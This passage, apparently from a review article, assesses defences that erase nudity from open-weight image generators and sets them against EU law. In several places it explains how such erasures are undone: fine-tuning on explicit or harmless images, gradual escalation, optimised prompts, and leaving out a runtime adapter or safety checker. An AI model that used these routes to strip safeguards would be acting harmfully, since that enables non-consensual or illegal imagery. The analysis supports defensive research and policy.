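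The assumption of random movement is doubtful, because fine-tuning in the Pokémon experiments seemed to partly reverse the safety change, which is movement in a definite direction. That leaves a first-order term, which flattening the curvature doesn't remove. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the trace can be small because large positive and negative curvatures cancel. They present the argument as a qualitative explanation, and the experiments are a better guide to how well the method works.

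### ResAlign after harmless fine-tuning

After fine-tuning on either harmless collection, ResAlign's nudity score stayed below 7%, less than a third of ESD's. Familiarity with the source doesn't explain the better result on DreamBench++, because ResAlign's rehearsals had used other pictures from DiffusionDB.

ResAlign's advantage looks smaller in a second test, in which Li and colleagues used 200 other prompts and a different classifier. After training on DiffusionDB pictures, 5.50% of ResAlign's images were unsafe, compared with 8.17% of ESD's. Those rates equal 33 and 49 images out of about 600, a difference that chance could nearly account for. The gap was clearer after training on DreamBench++, at 0.50% for ResAlign and 4.67% for ESD.

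Li and colleagues also used four personalisation methods, including two that had not appeared in the rehearsals, to teach the model a dog, painting styles, Pokémon and human faces. Nudity stayed at or below 0.5% in all four cases. The model reproduced the new subjects almost as well as an unerased one did, so the defence had not kept nudity low simply by making the model hard to train.

ResAlign also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two popular community models. Their scores were between 0.4% and 3.3% before fine-tuning and between 3.1% and 8.7% afterwards. These results show that little nudity returned, but not how much ResAlign had removed, because the paper doesn't give the scores of the unerased versions.

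ResAlign lowers general picture quality only slightly, with an FID of 18.18 against the base model's 16.90. It also trains the model to fail at explicit pictures, so the model often responds to prompts for them with mosaic patterns, distorted bodies or half-finished images, and sometimes does the same for harmless prompts with a similar meaning. Using ESD's loss instead gives safe and recognisable pictures, but the nudity score is 6.10% before fine-tuning and rises after LoRA fine-tuning to 8.20% on DreamBench++ and 11.82% on DiffusionDB.

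### GIFT and the use of forgetting

GIFT tries to make the model unable to represent the unwanted concept and does not simulate an attack. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, describe two levels of training. The lower level trains the whole denoising network on safe pictures with the ordinary loss. The upper level trains only the cross-attention layers, using harmful pictures and the loss

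$$\mathcal L_{immunize}=-\mathcal L(\theta;D_h)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{noise}$$

The first part makes the model worse at predicting noise on harmful pictures. The second pushes each layer's activity on those pictures towards random noise with the same mean and variance. A model may draw a concept badly while its inner layers still distinguish that concept from others, which would make the concept easier to relearn through fine-tuning. Scrambling the inner layers should prevent this, so GIFT targets the surviving knowledge more directly than a method that changes only the output.

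In practice, the program alternates between safe and harmful batches. Abdalla and colleagues expand two successive steps mathematically and find an extra term, which they credit with stopping the harmful-picture training from undoing the safe-picture training. Such a term appears whenever training alternates between two losses. Its sign suggests that it also tends to align the gradient for getting worse at harmful pictures with the gradient for getting better at safe ones, an effect the paper does not discuss. An attacker moves against the first gradient and so would make safe pictures worse, which is the effect meta-unlearning's gradient product is meant to have.

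Abdalla and colleagues report GIFT's results on nudity as example images, without scores. They immunised Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned it on explicit pictures. In the examples, which cover up to 2,500 fine-tuning steps, the immunised model produced noise or failed images, while an ESD model soon generated explicit content again. IMMA, an earlier immunisation method that simulates attacks, also blocked nudity but made the model worse at learning safe subjects.

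The tests on painting styles are more detailed and less favourable. ESD relearned Van Gogh's style within 100 steps. GIFT prevented this for about 600 steps, after which the model began to reproduce its training pictures even when the prompt asked for a cat in that style. The researchers count this as success because the model hadn't regained a general ability to use the style. The same result would be less of a success for nudity, because the model would still be producing explicit pictures.

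Abdalla and colleagues report one result that differs from the usual pattern of benign relearning. After immunising a model, they trained it for another 1,000 steps on harmless landscapes. It became better at safe pictures and, judging from the examples, more resistant to nudity. They leave the cause to future work. GIFT handles only one concept at a time, and they warn that it may damage safe content that resembles the unsafe kind.

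An older defence uses catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they learn something very different. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, proposed training the model to represent clean and harmful images as far apart as possible, which is supposed to make harmful images harder to learn later. The paper reports that the method kept clean generation intact and prevented harmful images after malicious fine-tuning.

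Li and colleagues got much worse results from its two variants, LCFDSD-NG and LCFDSD-LT. Both began from an ESD model, so ESD is the natural comparison. After fine-tuning on harmless pictures from either DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB, both had higher nudity scores than ESD alone. Their FIDs were 47.21 and 31.69, against 16.88 for ESD, so the extra training had badly damaged the pictures without making the erasure last longer. These tests used harmless data, and the method may do better against the harmful data it was designed for.

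### Ranking methods after harmless fine-tuning

Each of these papers chose its own prompts, detectors and training pictures, which makes their numbers hard to compare. SPQR, which Alam and colleagues first posted in November 2025, is an attempt at a common test. It covers benign fine-tuning by a provider. Four scores, each between 0 and 1, cover safety before fine-tuning ($S$), how well pictures match their prompts ($P$), picture quality ($Q$), and robustness, meaning how little safety the model loses afterwards ($R$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

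$$\mathrm{SPQR}=\frac{4}{1/S+1/P+1/Q+1/R}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one part is low, so high image quality can't make up for fragile safety. But combined with the formula for $R$, it makes the overall score extremely sensitive to small changes in harmful images after fine-tuning. A method that scores 0.9 for both safety and prompt matching and 0.8 for quality, with no change in harmful images, has an $R$ of 0.5 and an overall score of 0.73. If harmful images rise by three percentage points, $R$ falls to 0.05 and the overall score to 0.16.

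A different problem is that the quality score depends on which methods are compared. The best FID gets almost 1 and the worst almost 0. With the smallest value that Alam and colleagues suggest, 0.001, the method with the worst FID can't score above 0.004 overall, even if its pictures are only slightly worse than the other methods'. Adding one very bad method would raise its score substantially. Alam and colleagues advise readers to look at the order of the methods and not the size of the scores, but the choice of methods can change the order too.

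The detectors, NudeNet and LlavaGuard, are better validated than most. On 250 images labelled by three people, the two together missed 11% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. They did worst on violence, where they missed 17%.

No method in SPQR's published examples is immune to harmless fine-tuning. Models erased with ESD, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE all produced harmful pictures after it. Methods that were weak at the start failed after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues conclude that the highest-ranked methods succeed through "distribution-aware" alignment rather than simple erasure. Their overview of eleven existing defences omits meta-unlearning, ResAlign and GIFT.

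Some newer work, such as TEA (August 2026), still excludes relearning from its threat model, the set of attacks that a defence has to withstand.

### Longer training, other methods and informed attackers

The published tests put very different amounts of pressure on the three main defences:

| Defence | Longest run | Fine-tuning methods | Attacks designed around the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-unlearning | 300 steps on explicit pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | None reported |
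| ResAlign | 500 steps, apparently on harmless pictures | Full, LoRA and several personalisation methods | Two |
| GIFT | 2,500 steps on explicit pictures, without scores | DreamBooth and LoRA | None reported |

(DreamBooth is a method for teaching a generator a particular subject from a few pictures.)

Someone who holds the weights can train for as long as they like, so none of these limits is reassuring. GIFT's examples cover the longest training period, but its Van Gogh tests show that resistance can weaken after several hundred steps. ResAlign's score barely changed over 500 steps, which is good evidence of resistance when honest users fine-tune the model. If the fine-tuning images were harmless, though, it is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

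Li and colleagues' experiments also show that a defence can depend on which kind of fine-tuning is simulated during its training. A version of ResAlign that simulated only full fine-tuning scored 2.8% after full fine-tuning but 8.4% after LoRA. A version that simulated only LoRA scored 4.5% after LoRA and 9.6% after full fine-tuning. Simulating both gave scores of 3.0% after full fine-tuning and 5.1% after LoRA, and also helped against a method that neither version had simulated. Protection therefore carries over to new methods to some extent, but a developer can't simulate every method that users will invent.

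To imitate an attacker who knows how ResAlign works, the researchers changed the fine-tuning loss to push the weights away from their starting point, out of the region that ResAlign had made safe. This made little difference when they fine-tuned on harmless pictures. Fine-tuning on a wholly explicit set brought the nudity score to about 24%, compared with 36% for the base model, so ResAlign lost about two thirds of its effect. The researchers say that ordinary fine-tuning gives similar results, so knowing how ResAlign works did not help the attacker.

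Their second attack moved gradually from harmless pictures to explicit ones. Nudity stayed fairly low until the last stage, which used the full explicit set, and then rose further than it had with any single set. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker still needs enough harmful pictures, a requirement that mainly hinders people contributing to someone else's dataset.

Some erased knowledge also remains accessible without fine-tuning. Optimised prompts brought nudity back in 33.90% of attempts on ResAlign, compared with 83.05% for ESD and 24.58% for AdvUnlearn. Combining ResAlign with AdvUnlearn reduced the rate to 8.47%.

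The available outside tests come from competitors. Abdalla and colleagues tested IMMA to show GIFT's advantages, and Li and colleagues tested IMMA, meta-unlearning and the defence based on forgetting to show ResAlign's. Competitors may not tune a rival method as carefully as its inventors would, and Li and colleagues don't say which erasure method they combined with meta-unlearning. In their tests, meta-unlearning scored 11.28% after harmless training on DreamBench++ and 15.15% on DiffusionDB, while RECE did better at 7.4% and 11.6%. Two groups using different prompts and training pictures have found that RECE, which has no special protection against fine-tuning, can outlast erasures that have it.

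## Releasing open weights described as safe

These defences all start with a generator that has already learned from explicit pictures. A developer can instead remove such pictures before training, which should leave less to suppress afterwards. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022.

### What Stability AI filtered

The training images came from LAION-5B, a web collection that includes adult and violent material. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says the company took a subset chosen for visual appeal, then removed adult content with LAION's filter.

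According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers used a classifier to estimate the probability that each image was unsafe and set the cut-off at 0.1, which they describe as conservative. If the estimates were accurate, about nine in ten of the images just above the cut-off were harmless, so the filter was bound to discard many harmless images.

Many of those pictures showed people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter so that it made fewer false detections but still removed adult content. It then fine-tuned version 2.0 on the newly filtered data and released the result as version 2.1, a few weeks after 2.0.

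### What version 2 could still draw

Version 2.0 still drew nudity. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, it produced 52% as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4.

The filter may not account for the whole drop. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, so it encoded the same prompts differently. Fortune (2022) reported that cleaning the data had made explicit pictures harder to produce, while changes in how the tool encoded and received data had made it harder to imitate named artists. The shortage of people in the training data also matters because a model that draws people less often or less well will draw fewer naked people.

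Loosening the filter may have brought some nudity back. Gong and colleagues' counts for version 2.1 are 63% of those for 1.4, excluding feet, bellies and armpits. But Gandikota's group, which found 52%, used different detector settings, so the difference is only weak evidence.

Stability AI describes no filter for violence. Its model card lists "egregious violence and gore" among the misuses of the model, but the company took that list from the card of another generator, DALL·E Mini, so it is poor evidence of what version 2 can draw. Suriyakumar and colleagues provide better evidence. After they used UCE to erase violence and other unsafe content from version 2.1, Q16 still flagged about two thirds of the model's images. Stability AI claims in its card only that the filter "partially" mitigates the problem, which seems about right.

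### Whether users restored nudity

The evidence that users brought nudity back to version 2.0 is thin. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told critics of the filter that people could fine-tune the model on explicit content. His remark shows that he thought this was possible, but not how many people did it, how many pictures they needed or how well the results worked.

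The closest controlled evidence is Wu and colleagues' cat experiment, which used Stable Diffusion 2. Filtering did not prevent that attack, but the experiment had no unfiltered model for comparison, so it can't show whether the filter slowed the attack down.

People who downloaded the model may also have had no output filter. The change history of Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, includes an entry titled "disable safety checker". If the change did what its title suggests, the main protection in that copy was the selection of training data. The reason for the change isn't clear from the title alone.

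### Filtering compared with erasure

In principle, filtering nudity out of the training data should withstand later training better than erasure, because a model that was never trained on naked bodies has no suppressed ability to generate them that could be restored.

No published study of image generators appears to have tested this by fine-tuning a filtered model and an erased model on the same data. Such a study would need three versions of one generator: one trained on everything, a copy of that model with nudity erased, and one trained from scratch without explicit pictures. Friedrich and colleagues have already trained suitable models for the first and third, so the remaining steps are to create the second and fine-tune all three on the same data.

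Their existing results suggest that filtering unsafe images out of the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe, since even harmless fine-tuning increased unsafe output in their filtered model. Comparing that increase with those in erased models would mean little, because the prompts and detectors differed.

Language models are a more direct comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on such text, outperforming existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

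This is good evidence that filtering can outlast suppression, but the advantage is probably smaller for nudity. Knowledge of biological threats consists of many separate facts, most of which a model can't infer from ordinary biology. A naked body is much closer to what a filtered generator can already produce, since its training images include skin, faces, swimwear and perhaps anatomical drawings. Fine-tuning on a few explicit pictures might be enough to add what is missing.

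The filters also differed in their side effects. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, whereas Stability AI's filter removed many pictures of people. A stricter filter for nudity would presumably remove more. Violence might be even harder to filter, because it overlaps with news photographs, films, sport and history painting.

As with the prompt result, an image generator trained on filtered data might be unable to draw a naked body from a description but still able to alter or extend one in a picture the user uploads.

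### The cost of filtering

Filtering takes far more compute than erasure. RECE, an erasure method, computes its edit in about three seconds. The training schedule on Stability AI's model card for the 512-pixel version of Stable Diffusion 2 adds up to 1.4 million steps at 2,048 images a step, or about 2.9 billion images, counting repeats. A developer who later finds a gap in the filter has to repeat much of this training or accept the gap.

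In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) add that a detector passes its own biases on to the data it cleans. They note that OpenAI responded to this in DALL·E 3 by dividing unsafe content into specific cases, each with its own detector. They object that data cleaning has dealt only with sexual content, and argue that developers need a way to respond when laws and social norms change.

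Wei, Li and colleagues (*HOSE*, 2026) call filtering and output checks "a necessary first line of defense" but consider them limited, partly because users can get around them by fine-tuning the model. They propose editing the weights instead, changing the cross-attention layers only in directions that the concepts worth keeping barely use. They report that the edited model produces 80% less harmful content than the unedited one.

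Limiting the direction of the edit protects other concepts from the developer's change but does not restrict what a user can change later. The objection about fine-tuning therefore applies to edited weights as much as to filtered data, and Wei and colleagues need evidence from retraining to show that their edit resists fine-tuning better than filtering does.

Nothing forces a developer to choose between the two. Filtering can reduce what the model learns, and erasure can deal with what got through.

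### What Black Forest Labs claims for FLUX

Black Forest Labs combined the two approaches in FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an image-editing model it released with open weights in 2025. According to the model card, the company filtered several kinds of sexual content out of the original training data. It also worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known child sexual abuse material from the data used in later training, and then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress unwanted behaviour and concepts.

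The company also says that before release, outside evaluators tried to obtain illegal sexual imagery with text prompts, uploaded pictures or both. Black Forest Labs reports that the final version was highly resistant to these attempts, more so than similar open-weight models, but it gives no failure rates. Its licence requires users to run a content filter or review outputs by hand.

These tests concern the model as released. The card describes no test in which evaluators fine-tuned the model before trying the same prompts. The claim of high resistance may well be true for someone who downloads the weights and uses them unchanged, but these tests don't show whether it still holds after a few hundred steps of training.

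The independent experiments on FLUX didn't test the safety training that Black Forest Labs describes for Kontext. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the earlier FLUX.1 [dev], and Tae and colleagues were undoing erasures that researchers had added to it.

### The dispute over erasure in open weights

Lyu and colleagues describe fine-tuning a model to remove concepts before deployment as "enabling it to be safely released and distributed". Gandikota and colleagues make much the same claim for ESD. The claim holds against someone who can only switch off a filter, but Gao and colleagues showed that it fails against someone who can train the model.

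The adapter that Lyu and colleagues propose has an additional weakness in open releases. For one layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, it computes

$$y=Wx+\gamma(p)\,(v_{reg}^{T}x)\,v_{sig}$$

Here $v_{reg}$ measures how far the input points towards the erased concept, and $v_{sig}$ is the correction. The factor $\gamma(p)$ is close to 1 when the prompt $p$ resembles the concept's name and close to 0 when it doesn't, which protects unrelated pictures.

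If $\gamma$ were always 1, the developer could merge the correction into the weights as $W+v_{sig}v_{reg}^{T}$. Because $\gamma$ varies with the prompt, no single set of merged weights gives the same result. The correction has to run as a separate part of the program, and anyone with the files can leave that part out. A hosted service doesn't have this problem, and it can attach the same adapter to many models without training a new one for each.

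Li and colleagues are among those who doubt that any erased model can fully resist harmful data, even though they built one of the stronger defences. Mostaque, replying to his critics, similarly assumed that users could train filtered content back in, but he still thought the filter worth having. He argued that nobody had given a good reason to publish a model containing both explicit content and images of children.

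Whether erasure raises the cost of misuse depends on what else is available. Someone who wants explicit pictures can retrain the erased model or switch to another model that was never erased. The cost they actually face is roughly

$$C=\min(C_{retrain},\,C_{switch})$$

The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public, so even a perfect erasure would make little difference to a determined user, who could easily use the original instead. Erasure matters more when a new model draws much better than its predecessors and the developer has kept the unerased version private, since switching to another model would then mean accepting worse pictures.

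Even then, the advantage may not last. Once one person retrains the new model and shares the result, everyone else can download it, and $C_{switch}$ falls for all of them. Defences such as ResAlign make the first successful retraining harder, but they don't hinder people who copy the result. It is important to know how many people would give up if they had to do the training themselves, but no one seems to have measured this.

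The argument that erasure reduces accidental output is stronger. ESD-u removed most of the nudity that the base model produced on I2P, where many prompts don't ask for any. Ordinary users, and companies that build drawing apps on downloaded weights, benefit from this without doing anything.

But people often download open weights to fine-tune them, and harmless fine-tuning can remove most of this benefit, as training on the anime drawings did for one of Kim and colleagues' SDD models. How well erasure protects against accidents therefore depends on how well it survives harmless training, and RECE, ResAlign and Modular LoRA survive it much better than most methods.

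Hosted services are easier to defend because the provider keeps the weights, screens uploads and can repeat the erasure after each customer fine-tunes the model. Erasure is therefore worth using there, but that doesn't justify describing a model as safe when anyone can download its weights.

Some users object to the restrictions even if they work. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community for AI art, told The Decoder that the restrictions keep image generators from becoming useful tools, and compared a restricted generator to a brush that refuses to paint certain things. Nudity in art is lawful in many places, and erasure can't distinguish a life drawing from an abusive picture of a real person.

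### What EU law now prohibits

European law draws that distinction. A ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and on AI-generated intimate images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces it to the positions that the Council and the European Parliament adopted in March 2026.

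The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act. The part on intimate images covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It doesn't cover cartoonish depictions or nudity that doesn't depict an identifiable person. For child sexual abuse material, the only exception is for conduct that national law permits, such as police work or testing a system's compliance.

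The ban does not cover violence, and it covers only a small part of what erasure papers count as nudity. A generator could score 97% for nudity on invented people without breaking the rule on intimate images. A low I2P score is also weak evidence of whether someone could use the model to undress a particular person. Kim and colleagues' warning about fine-tuning erased models on photographs of one face is closer to the legal risk, because that training teaches the model what the person looks like and may also weaken the erasure.

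### Whom the ban binds

A provider is a company or person that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make the prohibited material. A provider with no such purpose can still break it if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

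A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who retrains a model at home for private use may fall outside this ban, although criminal law can still apply.

The amended Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based (text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Its general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover practices that Article 5 prohibits.

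It is less clear how the ban applies to weights released on their own. Article 5 concerns AI systems, which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models. The explanatory text does mention open-source releases as one way of distributing a system, so the legislators evidently considered them. A developer who publishes weights with working code and a demonstration page would struggle to argue that it had not released a system.

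### Whether retraining by others counts

Retraining by others can count against the original developer, but probably only if the retraining is easy. This depends on what "significant technical modification" means, which neither Article 5 nor its explanatory text defines.

Users of the first Stable Diffusion could remove its output filter by deleting a line of code, which is hard to describe as significant. Collecting explicit pictures and training the model on them for hundreds of steps seems much more significant. LoRA falls between these cases because it changes what the model can draw, but the user may only need to load a small file that someone else has trained.

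Benign fine-tuning raises a different difficulty because nobody is trying to get around the erasure. If a developer advertises a model as easy to personalise, and routine personalisation weakens the erasure, a regulator could reasonably call the result foreseeable. The European Union asks for safeguards that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material. The text does not explicitly require tests after fine-tuning, but without them a developer would struggle to demonstrate that its safeguards meet this standard in a model that most customers retrain.

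The explanatory text lists examples of suitable safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. It doesn't name concept erasure, though the list is open-ended. Several of these measures work only while the provider controls the system. Someone who publishes weights can clean the data and train the model beforehand, but can't monitor how other people use the copies they download.

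Providers must also respond when they learn of misuse, taking corrective steps that are reasonable for the system and how they released it. An open-weight developer might have to publish a better-protected version or ask a hosting site to remove a derivative, but could hardly be required to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Whoever retrains the model also has duties. If they offer a system whose purpose is to undress people, they appear to be a provider themselves, and the original developer's safeguards would not excuse them.

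Developers of large image generators may have separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. EUbusiness reports that the Commission's guidelines count a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations, with exemptions for open-source models that meet transparency conditions. Stable Diffusion 2 was probably close to that threshold. Its model card lists 200,000 hours on A100 chips, although under a heading that refers to version 1. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the training took about $0.9\times10^{23}$ operations.

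### Enforcement

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. The requests concern finished apps and the services that help people find them.

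Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina, who expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies to think more about safeguards. His case for the law is close to the modest case for erasure, since each is made on the understanding that some people will get around the obstacle. The law's one advantage is that it can still apply to someone who has retrained the weights.

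The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Open-weight developers could ask the Commission whether loading a ready-made LoRA counts as a significant technical modification.
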